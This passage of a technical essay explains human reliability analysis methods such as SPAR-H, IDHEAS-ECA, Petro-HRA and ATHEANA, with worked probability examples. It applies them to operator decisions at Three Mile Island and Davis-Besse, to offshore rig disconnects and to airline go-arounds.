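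Before the plant could restart, the NRC required a new procedure that told operators to trip as soon as they had positive indication of a trip demand, without first assessing the whole plant. The agency accepted that this would cause a few needless shutdowns. In a walk-through, its staff found that an operator could complete all the control room steps in less than half a minute.

The training was less convincing. Operators had to memorize seven steps for stopping a reactor that had failed to trip, but only one of five randomly sampled test papers listed them all correctly. The course didn't have operators practice the steps. Inspectors also saw at least ten indicators with an apparently burned-out bulb on the status panel that the new procedure relied on.

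### SPAR-H

A rehearsed trip and the confusion at Salem differed in more than the time available. The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H), which David Gertman, Harold Blackman and colleagues published in 2005, uses eight performance shaping factors (PSFs): available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes.

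The analyst starts with a base failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, then multiplies it by a number for each performance shaping factor (PSF). For a diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the estimate by 10, and a very generous allowance multiplies it by 0.01. High stress multiplies the estimate by 2 and high complexity by 5. If there is not enough time to do the task, the failure probability is 1.

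Suppose a crew has barely enough time to diagnose a highly complex fault under high stress. The product of the multipliers is 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, and 0.01 × 100 is 1, which would mean certain failure. A fourth bad condition would push the answer above 1, which no probability can be. When three or more PSFs are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

HEP = NP/(N(P − 1) + 1)

where N is the base value and P is the product of the multipliers. In this case the HEP is 1/(0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1/1.99, or about 0.50.

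The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base value of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 99, so failure is slightly more likely than success. The HEP stays below 1 however large the combined multiplier, P, becomes. If the displays were also missing or misleading, a further multiplier of 50 would raise P to 5,000 and the HEP to 0.98.

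Because the correction starts only at the third unfavourable PSF, adding a bad condition can lower the HEP. For example, a crew might have barely adequate time and little experience, each with a multiplier of 10. With only two unfavourable PSFs, the analyst applies no correction, and the HEP is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the crew is also under high stress, P rises to 200, the correction applies, and the HEP falls to 0.67, even though stress should make an error more likely. An analyst can avoid this anomaly by applying the correction in every case.

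Overlap between the factors is a more serious difficulty. A shortage of time is stressful, and a complex fault leaves less spare time in the same number of minutes, so applying three multipliers may count the same problem more than once. The estimate also changes in large steps from one rating to the next. In the example with three multipliers, rating the time as nominal instead of barely adequate would lower it from 0.5 to 0.1.

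SPAR-H is quick to apply and leaves a clear record of why an estimate is high, which helps a plant decide what to fix. The probability itself deserves less trust. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) warns that, without data specific to the context, a human error probability can only be a best estimate. It argues that the real value of an analysis is often the understanding of the task gained by doing it.

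### IDHEAS-ECA

A crew can fail because it runs out of time or because it makes an error. Time-reliability curves estimate the two together, and SPAR-H treats available time as a multiplier on the probability of error. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA separately estimates the probability of running out of time (Pt) and the probability of cognitive failure (Pc), then combines them.

To find Pt, the analyst compares two uncertain quantities, the time the crew needs and the time the plant allows. If both are lognormal and independent, the comparison has a simple form:

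Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(A50/R50)/√(σ_A² + σ_R²))

where A50 and R50 are the median times available and required, and σ_A and σ_R are their spreads. Suppose the crew needs a median of 4 minutes with a spread of 0.6. If the plant allows exactly 10 minutes, Pt is 0.063, as on the curve. If 10 minutes is only a median, with a spread of 0.4, Pt rises to 0.10. An analyst who enters a single best guess for the available time will therefore tend to understate the risk when the crew usually has time to spare.

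If Pc is 0.05, the total failure probability with the uncertain 10-minute limit is about 0.15. If the median time available is an hour, Pt falls below 1 in 10,000, but the total is still 0.05. The method therefore deals with the main fault of the curves, because extra time no longer removes the estimated risk of a wrong diagnosis or an unwillingness to act. It still depends on a good value for Pc, and it does not directly measure how often crews decide to wait.

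The analyst calculates Pc from 20 influencing factors, which the NRC groups under environment, system, personnel and task. Three of them set the base probability of failure: how familiar the scenario is, whether reliable information is available, and how complex the task is. The rest are weights applied to that base. Time pressure is one of these weights, so a short deadline can increase the risk through both Pt, because the crew may not finish, and Pc, because people who hurry make more mistakes.

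IDHEAS-ECA also combines the weights differently from SPAR-H. It adds up the amounts by which the weights exceed 1, then adds 1, whereas SPAR-H multiplies the weights. Weights of 10, 2 and 5 therefore raise a base value by a factor of 1 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 15 in IDHEAS-ECA and 100 in SPAR-H. With a base of 0.01, IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.15 and SPAR-H gives 0.50 after its correction. This compares only the arithmetic, because the two methods assign different numbers to the same conditions. Still, when a crew faces several adverse conditions, the estimate depends heavily on how the method combines them.

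The NRC developed the method partly because its commissioners had asked for either a single HRA model or guidance on when to use each one. Its staff also wanted to cover situations that older methods handled poorly, including accidents at reactors already shut down and the use of portable emergency equipment.

### A drilling rig that drives off position

Oil companies adopted these methods later than the nuclear industry did. In 2012, researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) and several partners began developing Petro-HRA, a version of SPAR-H for offshore accidents. According to IFE's *The Petro-HRA Project*, they published the method in 2017, and the oil company Equinor later paid for an update that drew on ten analyses and on user interviews.

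One of the main examples is a drive-off. Many floating rigs have no anchors and hold their position over the well with computer-controlled thrusters. In a drive-off, the thrusters push the rig away from the well. The riser tilts as the rig moves, and if the rig reaches the physical limit while still attached, it can damage the riser or the equipment on the well. The crew's last resort is the emergency disconnect, which the crew of the Deepwater Horizon tried in 2010 after a blowout.

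*Petro-HRA* (Bye, Laumann and colleagues, 2016) divides the operator's task into four steps: detect, diagnose, decide and act. In a drive-off, the operator has to notice that the rig is moving, recognise that its own thrusters are driving it, decide that it cannot safely stay connected, and start the disconnect. The tutorial chapter *Human Reliability Analysis in the Petroleum Industry* uses the same scenario on a semi-submersible rig to show how the analysis accounts for displays and controls.

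Time is the main constraint on these decisions. Bye, Laumann and colleagues (2016) observe in *Petro-HRA, a New Method for Human Reliability Analysis in the Petroleum Industry* that offshore operators may have only minutes or even seconds to respond. The analyst draws a timeline of the accident and the crew's tasks, noting which tasks can overlap and which must wait for others. Available time runs from the first cue until harm would occur if nobody acted. Required time runs from the same cue until the task is complete. For a disconnect, this includes the seconds the machinery needs to cut the pipe and release the riser.

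Suppose a rig reaches its physical limit 90 seconds after the first alarm and its disconnect sequence takes 45 seconds. The crew then has 45 seconds to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide and press the button. If the median crew needs 30 seconds, with a σ of 0.6, about 25% of crews will be too late. Making the sequence 15 seconds faster would cut this to about 12% with the same crews.

Petro-HRA uses nine PSFs: time, threat stress, task complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, the adequacy of the organisation, teamwork, and the physical working environment. Its developers redefined several of SPAR-H's factors to reduce their overlap. They also chose some much larger multipliers:

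| PSF | Most unfavourable rating | Other unfavourable ratings | Most favourable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | HEP = 1 | 50, 10 | 0.1 |
| Threat stress | 25 | 5, 2 | 1 |
| Task complexity | 50 | 10, 2 | 0.1 |

Threat stress covers threats to the operator's life, to other people's lives, and to the operator's self-esteem and professional status. An operator on a rig may face all of these at once, because failing to disconnect could kill people and disconnecting needlessly could damage a career. The PSF raises the estimated chance of failure for both kinds of threat but does not distinguish an operator who freezes from one who holds off to avoid blame.

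For the hypothetical rig, an analyst might rate time as moderately unfavourable (a multiplier of 10) and threat stress as low (a multiplier of 5). Multiplying Petro-HRA's base value of 0.01 by both gives an HEP of 0.5. If a faster disconnect or an earlier alarm made the time nominal, the HEP would fall to 0.05. Bye and colleagues list an HEP above 0.1 among the signs that an event needs closer attention, so this change would move the task below that threshold.

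Much of the timeline comes from interviews with the operators, and Bye and colleagues warn that operators can be reluctant to admit that things could go wrong. They advise analysts to ask what might happen if someone less experienced were on duty, rather than asking operators directly about their own errors. An optimistic answer can badly distort the result when crews have so little time to spare. If the true median on the hypothetical rig were 40 seconds instead of 30, 42% of crews, rather than 25%, would disconnect too late.

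## Misreading the plant and turning off its protection at Three Mile Island

A prompt but wrong action can look like a success on a time-reliability curve. At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the reactor tripped, and its emergency cooling system started automatically and was working. Within five minutes, the operators cut back the cooling that the reactor needed because they misunderstood the state of the plant.

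### The first hours

Three Mile Island Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor, in which a closed loop of water carries heat from the core to the steam generators. According to the EPRI Journal's *Nuclear Safety After TMI* (1980), a pressure of about 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi) keeps this water liquid at about 600°F (316°C). A tank on the loop, called the pressurizer, controls the pressure. Its lower half holds water and its upper half holds a cushion of steam. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high. If that valve sticks open, operators can close a block valve on the same line.

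At 4:00:37 a.m., maintenance work elsewhere in the plant stopped the pumps that feed the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves in their pipes closed during the previous two days, so no water got through. In the table, the times up to the reactor trip come from the EPRI Journal, and the later ones come from the presidential commission under John Kemeny that investigated the accident.

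| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pressure rises and the relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor trips automatically |
| 13 seconds | Pressure falls enough for the relief valve to close, but it stays open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically, at about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut the other's flow to under 100 gallons a minute |
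| 8 minutes | An operator finds the closed feedwater valves and opens them |
| 15 minutes | A disc on the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge bursts |
| 73 to 100 minutes | Operators turn off the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close the block valve |

A tripped reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 1% two hours later. Closing the block valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water, and the crew did not restore strong injection until about an hour later. About half of the core melted. According to the NRC's chronology, operators restored forced cooling at 7:50 that evening by restarting main coolant pumps.

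### Why the water level rose

In normal operation the pressurizer is the only part of the loop that contains steam, so its water level shows whether the rest of the loop is full. If a pipe in the loop leaks, the level and the pressure fall together. But if the relief valve leaks, steam escapes from the top of the pressurizer, the pressure drops, and water flows up from the loop towards the opening. The falling pressure also lowers the boiling point. Water at 600°F boils once the pressure drops to about 1,540 psi, and the steam that forms in the loop pushes more water into the pressurizer.

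If one ignores changes in the density of the water, the volumes must balance:

change in pressurizer water = water injected − water lost + steam formed elsewhere in the loop

Suppose the pumps have injected 5 cubic metres of water, the leak has removed 15, and boiling has produced 20 cubic metres of steam. The pressurizer has gained 10 cubic metres of water, while the plant as a whole has lost 10. The operators' training left out the steam. If steam is ignored, a rising level can only mean that the pumps are adding water faster than the plant is losing it.

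The level gauge was working properly. EG&G Idaho, a contractor that later studied the level readings from the first 1,000 minutes, found that experiments reproducing the accident produced a very similar rise in level. The plant measured the level with three independent instruments, which already guarded against a single stuck gauge. A fourth would only have strengthened the crew's mistaken belief. The operators needed to compare temperature with pressure, which would have shown that the water was boiling. They had both readings, but no instrument combined them.

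### A sensible action on a false belief

Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, taught operators never to let emergency injection fill the pressurizer completely, a condition operators call "solid". Water hardly compresses, so without the pressurizer's steam cushion a small change in temperature or volume causes a large swing in pressure, which can damage equipment. Mike Derivan, a former shift supervisor at a sister plant, Davis-Besse, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that an operator who broke this rule on the supplier's simulator would fail the certification exam.

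Whether to cut injection depends on the probability of a leak, p, and on how much worse core damage would be than a solid plant. If core damage is r times as bad, the crew should keep injecting whenever

p × r > 1 − p

or p > 1/(1 + r). With r at 1,000, even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a leak is enough to justify continuing. The crew's decision makes sense only if they thought a leak less likely than that, or core damage much less serious or less likely to follow. They had grounds for both beliefs. The rising level seemed to rule out a leak, and Derivan says that trained operators of the time thought a core meltdown was not even possible. On those beliefs, throttling the pumps protected the plant from the only danger in sight. In reality it cut off most of the water that could have replaced what was escaping.

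This defence fits the first few minutes much better than the next two hours. The pressure stayed low, the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, water collected in the basement of the reactor building, and the coolant pumps shook because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew could explain some of these signs away. They thought the relief valve had closed because a light on the panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. The valve had also leaked slightly before the accident, so operators were used to a hot pipe. Still, one of the plant's procedures listed a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open valve. According to the NRC's later analysis, the crew overlooked the possibility of steam in the loop for a long time despite numerous symptoms.

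The crew closed the block valve at the prompting of a supervisor who had come in for the next shift. Unlike the crew, the supervisor had not spent two hours fitting each new reading to their first explanation.

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, Davis-Besse lost feedwater to a steam generator and its relief valve stuck open. Pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the crew turned off the injection pumps. Derivan, who was in charge of the shift, writes that all five licensed operators involved either took part in the decision or went along with it.

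After about 20 minutes the operators realised that the valve was open. They closed its block valve, and the core was unharmed. Even then they hesitated to restart injection. They now understood why the level had gone off the scale, but the reading was still high and they had been trained to act on it. They also had more time than the Three Mile Island crew would have, because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and its fuel gave off much less heat after the trip.

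The usual allowance for dependence between operators would have badly overestimated the value of having five people in the room. At THERP's high level of dependence, each additional person has roughly an even chance of catching an error, so four colleagues would all miss it about 6% of the time. These operators had all learned the same rule from the same supplier, so the right assumption for this mistake was complete dependence, which means the other four added no chance of catching it.

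Babcock & Wilcox had the information it needed to warn its customers. On 1 November 1977 an engineer named Kelly wrote a memo noting that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection without regard to the pressure. Kelly asked colleagues for their thoughts and suggested guidelines. Another engineer, Walters, replied on 10 November that the operators had responded correctly for their training. Walters had consulted the training department, and both assumed that level and pressure would move in the same direction during a leak. Derivan points out that Kelly never said plainly in the memo that the plant had behaved in a way nobody expected.

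In February 1978 another of the company's engineers, Bert Dunn, proposed specific instructions for when operators could stop injection. Other staff worried that following them might make the plant solid, and their questions went unanswered for months. The instructions had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

The plant's report on the Davis-Besse event did not describe turning off injection as an error. Derivan says that its main author had been in the control room and agreed with the decision, and that the NRC's regional office objected to the omission. A researcher gathering human reliability data by counting the errors listed in such reports would have found none for this event, even though the crew had turned off a protection that the plant needed.

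Derivan made the same decision as the Three Mile Island crew, so he has an interest in defending it. But Walters wrote his reply sixteen months before the accident, so the reply is good evidence that the supplier shared the operators' misunderstanding. The Kemeny commission listed operator error as a cause of the accident and the supplier's failure to act on Davis-Besse as a contributing factor. Derivan thinks this misplaces the blame, since about a dozen operators at two plants had done what their training required.

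### Putting a probability on a mistaken belief

An analyst modelling a small leak before 1979 would have asked whether the injection pumps would start and, if they did not, whether the crew would start them by hand. Both questions concern omissions. To include a crew that turns off working pumps, the analyst would have had to imagine why competent people would want to do that. THERP's tables do not help with this, because the operators at Three Mile Island used the switch they intended to use.

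The main part of an ATHEANA analysis is imagining situations in which a wrong action looks right. The NRC (2000) describes a structured search for unsafe acts and the contexts that lead to them. A team of operators, human reliability specialists and risk analysts starts with a base case, which is how everyone expects the plant and crew to behave after a given fault, and then looks for deviations from it. An "error-forcing context" is a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that makes an unsafe act likely. At Three Mile Island, the plant conditions included the open valve and the rising level, and the performance shaping factors included the training and the misleading light.

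The probability of failure is a sum over these contexts:

P(failure) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe act | context)

Suppose that 2% of the leaks that start emergency injection are at the top of the pressurizer. For the second factor there are two real cases, and both crews cut injection. If every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, two cases out of two give an estimate of 0.75, with a 90% range from 0.37 to 0.98. The other inputs are invented for illustration:

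| Context | P(context) | P(crew cuts injection) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in a pipe, level falls | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Leak at the top of the pressurizer, level rises | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.015 |

The total is 0.016, and nearly all of it comes from the rare context. An analyst who overlooked that context would report 0.001, which is too low by a factor of 16. New training that reduced the 0.75 to 0.05 would cut the total to 0.002, while a better label on the pump switch would not change the second row.

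The sum is valid only if the contexts do not overlap, and it leaves out any context the team fails to imagine. Stuart Lewis, Erik Hollnagel and two other specialists reviewed a draft of the method in Seattle in June 1998. One of them doubted that even a good team with plenty of time would find some of the most important contexts, because these can depend on subtle interactions between plant and people.

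### The objection to expert judgement

The reviewers liked ATHEANA's treatment of errors of commission, which one called more extensive than any other published approach. They were much less impressed with its quantification. Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, in *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*, quote the complaint that it was "excessively dependent on expert judgement" and might therefore be unreliable. The reviewers also found the method cumbersome and probably expensive, and one doubted that a power company would pay for it just for a better description of how things go wrong.

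Small disagreements between experts can produce large differences in the result. If one expert puts the probability of the rare context at 0.02 and the probability of the unsafe act in that context at 0.75, the two multiply to 0.015. If another expert puts them at 0.002 and 0.25, the product is 0.0005, which is 30 times smaller. There have been too few real events to show which expert is right.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC from outside, accepted part of this objection. In *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, "Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines"* (1999), it judged the descriptive part of ATHEANA advanced but said that the quantitative part still needed significant development. It thought some expert judgement was unavoidable, but complained that the method ignored a large body of existing work on how to question experts and combine their answers. It also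 wanted the analysis to cover a plant's safety culture, since operators may have to balance safety against cost.

To make the judgements more disciplined, NRC staff responded with a formal procedure for eliciting probabilities from analysts who know the plant and the context. The agency published a user's guide to ATHEANA in 2007, and its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) covers expert elicitation more generally. Defenders can add that THERP's tables also rest largely on judgement, and that with ATHEANA experts at least judge a specific situation. Consistency is a problem across the field. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, a 2006 review of ten methods and tools, lists two frequent criticisms of HRA: differences between practitioners and differences between the methods' assumptions.

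Formal elicitation lets others trace and challenge an estimate, but it does not protect against a mistake that all the experts share. A panel drawn from the Babcock & Wilcox training department in 1978 would probably have assumed that level and pressure fall together, and would have given the dangerous context a probability near zero. A panel that included someone from the Davis-Besse control room might have done better. This strongly supports using ATHEANA's mixed teams and keeping good records of near misses, but it gives little reason to trust the final number to within a factor of ten.

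Some reviewers also objected to the word "error", because the thinking behind an unsafe act may be appropriate in most situations and look like an error only in hindsight. Forester and colleagues agreed to consider dropping the term "error mechanism". The change would suit Three Mile Island, where the rule against filling the pressurizer was sound for ordinary operation. It would not affect the calculation, which includes the loss of cooling regardless of who was to blame.

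### Changes after the accident

In April 1979 the NRC gave owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors criteria for ending emergency injection. Unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over, the crew had to keep injecting for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. At 1,540 psi, for example, water boils at 600°F, so the coolant had to be no hotter than 550°F before they could stop. If the margin later fell below 50°F, they had to resume injection. At Three Mile Island, the coolant had reached its boiling point about six minutes into the accident. Under the new rule, the crew would have had to keep the pumps running, regardless of what they believed about the leak or how high the level rose.

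The symptom-based procedures that followed applied the same idea to other emergencies. Under the older procedures, a crew that made the wrong diagnosis would follow the wrong instructions. Under the new ones, operators check whether the core has enough cooling and restore it if not. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that the industry had considered many deviations from expected plant behaviour when it wrote the new procedures, and urged ATHEANA's developers to use that work.

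The NRC also required a reliable indication of whether the relief valve was open and a display of the margin to boiling. Each shift gained a technical adviser, an engineer who does not operate the controls and can assess the plant as a whole. The newly arrived supervisor at Three Mile Island shows why such a person might help. Davis-Besse suggests a limit to this help, because an adviser with the same training as the crew could easily have agreed with them.

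The best evidence that these changes helped comes from a similar fault at the Ginna plant in New York. In January 1982 a steam generator tube burst there, and a pressurizer relief valve stuck open while the crew were reducing the pressure. The operators saw that the valve had not closed and promptly shut its block valve. A single event cannot show how much of the improvement came from the instruments and how much from operators already knowing about Three Mile Island.

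The long-term record also supports this conclusion, but less strongly than it appears to. American commercial water-cooled reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident, and they have since run for more than 4,000 without another core melting. Even if the risk had stayed constant, a single accident would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in the earlier period. Equipment, maintenance and management also changed after 1979, so the record cannot show how much of any improvement came from the procedures.

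The new rules also had a drawback. At Ginna, the crew were slow to stop injection, and the pumps kept forcing coolant through the broken tube into the steam generator, where a safety valve opened and released some of it to the air. After Three Mile Island, operators had good reason to fear stopping injection too early, but in some accidents, including a burst tube, they also have to stop it in time.

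## Reluctance to stop when stopping is costly

The crew at Three Mile Island cut back emergency cooling because they misread the plant. Six years later, a crew at Davis-Besse knew that their reactor had lost its normal cooling, but the shift supervisor still put off an expensive emergency measure. The reactor had already tripped automatically, so he was not deciding whether to shut it down. But he faced the same kind of choice as an operator considering a costly manual trip, because the measure would prevent an accident if the danger was real and waste a great deal of money if it was not.

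### Davis-Besse, 9 June 1985

At 1:35 a.m. one of the Davis-Besse plant's two main feedwater pumps stopped. Feedwater boils in the steam generators, carrying heat away from the reactor. With less feedwater, the reactor coolant's pressure rose, and the reactor tripped 30 seconds later. A false signal then closed valves on the main steam pipes. This cut off the steam that drove the second pump, which slowed down over the next few minutes. This account follows the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985).

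The plant had two steam-driven auxiliary pumps as a backup, designed to start automatically when the water got low. One operator had been trained to start such systems by hand just before they would start automatically, and went to do so with the supervisor's permission. The controls were five identical pairs of buttons at knee height on a back panel. The operator pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure, instead of the fourth pair, for low water. The control system responded as if two steam pipes had broken and shut both steam generators off from the backup supply.

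THERP gives this kind of slip a nominal probability of 0.003. The operator had never started the system by hand, and the training simulator did not include it. The plant's owner had told the NRC in January that the buttons needed improvement, and planned to change them by late 1986.

The supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute, and the mistake would hardly have mattered if the equipment had then worked. But the two valves that had closed would not reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had shut down because they were spinning too fast. Nobody could fix either problem from the control room.

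| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:40 | The main feedwater supply ends |
| 1:41 | An operator presses the wrong buttons |
| 1:42 | The supervisor corrects the error, but the valves stay closed |
| 1:44 | Operators leave to open the valves and restart the pumps by hand |
| 1:49 | Both steam generators meet the procedure's definition of "dry" |
| 1:51 | A small electric startup pump begins to deliver water |
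| 1:53 | The first auxiliary pump delivers water and the coolant temperature peaks |
| 1:55 | The second auxiliary pump delivers water |

With both steam generators dry and no feedwater, the procedure called for feed-and-bleed, in which operators pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through the pressurizer's relief valve and other vents. This spills radioactive coolant into the containment building, which would have kept the plant shut for days of cleaning. Operators could set up all of it from the control room, according to the NRC training manual *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008).

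The operator watching the steam generators twice suggested feed-and-bleed. The operations superintendent told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it if no auxiliary pump was working within a minute. The supervisor waited for the people in the pump rooms, and later told investigators that feed-and-bleed was "a pretty drastic step" that would have been wrong to take prematurely.

The recovery depended on fast work. The assistant shift supervisor opened four valves and fitted the fuses for the startup pump in about 4 minutes, which had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes in a walk-through. Two equipment operators spent about 5 minutes on the auxiliary pumps without success, because neither had done the task before. A more experienced colleague then arrived and opened the steam valves with a wrench. The plant had been without feedwater for nearly 12 minutes, but the core was undamaged.

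### The stopping threshold

The rule for the injection pumps at Three Mile Island can be extended to any costly stop. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the net loss that a needed stop avoids. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and continuing has an expected cost of pL. The decider should therefore stop when

p > C/(C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is about 1%. If the person deciding gives a needless stop a weight of 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 9%. When the probability of danger is between 1% and 9%, this person will carry on even though the organisation would be better off stopping.

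The two may agree on all the facts. More training in diagnosis would not settle their disagreement, and better instruments would help only by making such intermediate probabilities less common.

Blame, embarrassment and fear of acting without authority can make C feel larger than it is, as with the platform managers who waited for permission during the 1988 Piper Alpha fire. C can also include physical harm. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders.

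A low threshold also produces many false alarms. Of every 100 stops made at a probability just over 1%, about 99 will turn out to be needless. An operator who follows the rule may therefore look overcautious. If managers penalise needless stops, they increase the operator's C and raise the threshold.

The NRC's later review of the event allows a rough estimate for feed-and-bleed. The NRC's *Issue 122* assumes that a needless use would take six months to clean up, much longer than the "days" in the original investigation. It puts the lifetime cost of needless uses at $400,000 per plant, for a rate of 5 in every 10,000 years of reactor operation. For core melts at a rate of 3.3 in 100,000 years, the lifetime cost is $1.2 million. Both figures use a 5% discount rate. Over 24 years of remaining operation, they imply about $58 million for each needless use and $2.6 billion for each core melt avoided.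 The threshold is then

58/(58 + 2,600) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. This counts only the money that the plant's owner would lose, and including harm to the public would lower it. The supervisor's delay also saved the owner less than it might seem, because the plant stayed shut for more than three months after the event anyway.

### Sound judgement or a gamble

The threshold treats the decision as now or never, but the supervisor could wait a few minutes and still use feed-and-bleed. Let r be the chance that feedwater returns during the wait, and d the added chance that feed-and-bleed fails because it starts late. Waiting saves C if the water returns and risks L if it does not, so it is the better choice when

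rC > (1 − r)dL

With the costs above, L is about 45 times C. If the supervisor was 90% sure that the pumps would come back, waiting made sense as long as the delay added less than 20 percentage points to the chance of failure. If the supervisor was only 50% sure, the limit was about 2 percentage points.

Several facts favour the supervisor. Operators had gone to work on three pumps, any one of which could supply some water. The operators and plant management believed they had 30 minutes before they had to act to keep the core covered. Only about 9 minutes had passed when the steam generators met the procedure's definition of dry, and the startup pump began to deliver water less than 3 minutes later.

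The supervisor may not have known that the plant had reached the point for feed-and-bleed. The procedure defined "dry" as a water level under 8 inches, or a pressure below 960 psi and falling. The level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, which made 8 inches hard to read, and the control room had no chart of steam pressure over time. The computer display that should have provided both was out of order. The supervisor told investigators that the plan was to act once the procedure required it. To that extent, the failure was in understanding, the third of the five conditions, rather than in deciding.

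However, the recovery was less certain than it may have looked from the control room. The NRC investigators thought that the two equipment operators might well have failed without help. In the reactor supplier's calculations, opening the relief valve and starting both makeup pumps at 30 minutes would only have delayed the uncovering of the core until a little over an hour into the accident, unless the startup pump was also running. Those calculations assumed a more severe accident, starting at full power with an immediate loss of all feedwater and outside electricity. They still suggest that feed-and-bleed was becoming less effective while the supervisor held it in reserve.

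The few minutes of actual delay look defensible on this evidence, since d was probably small that early. Planning to wait until the pumps returned or the 30 minutes ran out would have been a gamble. The good outcome does not show which the supervisor intended, but the stated willingness to use feed-and-bleed if "it comes to that" suggests a short delay.

In a later risk study, the most likely sequence leading to core damage had an estimated probability of about 0.0047, or 1 in 210, given the equipment that had failed. That sequence includes the failure of feed-and-bleed, and according to the NRC training manual, the supervisor's hesitancy "could have led to this failure". The manual also includes a question for trainees about why a supervisor may be reluctant to use the method. The 0.0047 figure describes the whole event and does not isolate the risk that the delay added.

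Risk studies commonly used a failure probability of 0.015 for feed-and-bleed after a reactor trip. After reviewing the Davis-Besse event, NRC staff thought this too optimistic and used 0.10, a figure they said was based purely on judgement. This change raised the estimated yearly probability of a core melt by about 8 in 100,000 for a plant with two auxiliary feedwater lines, but by only about 1 in 100,000 for a plant with three, because the crew would so rarely need feed-and-bleed. The NRC closed the issue in 1989 without new requirements, on the grounds that plants were already improving their procedures.

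### Landing from an unstable approach

One nuclear event is weak evidence of how common reluctance is. Airlines provide far more cases, because pilots regularly face the same kind of decision: whether to go around. In a go-around, the crew break off a landing, climb away and try again. Airlines generally require one when an approach is unstable, meaning that below a given height the aircraft is outside set limits, such as those for speed, rate of descent and alignment. Crews have the training, authority and controls to go around.

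Flight crews seldom abandon a landing when their approach is unstable. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), a Foundation official says that about 96% of approaches are stable and that only around 3% of the others end in a go-around. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and crews continue about 388 of them.

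To find out why pilots continue unstable approaches instead of going around, Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, surveyed pilots and managers worldwide in two separate online surveys. Pilots did not think the criteria for a go-around were realistic in day-to-day flying. They were not very aware of the risks, and they communicated poorly with each other about the decision. Managers were largely disengaged from the problem. Continuing an unstable approach had become normal across the industry.

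The Foundation studied 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, and judged that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. But in just over half of the excursions, the approach was stable and the problem arose only during the landing. *Go Around Decision Making*, a set of slides by Curtis, reports that 66% of the 277 aircraft that veered off the side had made a stable approach, compared with 37% of the 243 that ran off the end.

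If the share of approaches that were unstable was 4% throughout the period, then by these counts an unstable approach was about 12 times as likely as a stable one to end in a veer-off and about 40 times as likely to end in an overrun. It was about 22 times as likely to end in an excursion of either kind.

Even so, the risk on any one approach is small. If one landing in a million ended in an excursion, the rate after an unstable approach would be about 12 in a million. By the stopping rule, a go-around would then be worthwhile only if an excursion were more than 80,000 times as bad as a go-around. That may be true when the excursion kills people, but it is not obvious for every minor deviation.

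Go-arounds also carry risks. Pilots reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft performance limit, and the risk of losing control is higher than in other phases of flight. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. They also estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They appear to have calculated this as 83% of the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing, which would mean applying a result for runway excursions to every other accident in those phases.

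Most of the landings that pilots continued would have ended safely whatever they decided, so the 3% figure does not mean that pilots fail to make 97% of the stops that matter. It does show that crews can have training, authority and a written rule and still make very few stops. It does not show whether crews are better at going around from the most dangerous approaches. Accident records cannot settle this either, because approaches that crews broke off safely never appear in them as excursions.

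### How HRA treats reluctance

Dougherty, in *Context and human reliability analysis*, wrote that the plant risk studies of the early 1990s were known to omit errors of diagnosis and decision-making. The most direct attempt to fill this gap was INTENT, a method that Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) designed to estimate what they called errors of intention, in which someone correctly carries out a wrong decision. They noted that earlier researchers had used "reluctance factor" to describe how an action's consequences affect people's willingness to take it.

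They first looked for data. A computerised bank of nuclear error rates contained no errors of intention at all. They then reviewed more than 250 incident reports from nuclear plants and drew up a list of 20 ways in which such errors arise. Seven specialists estimated a probability for each under the best and worst working conditions. These are the entries closest to reluctance:

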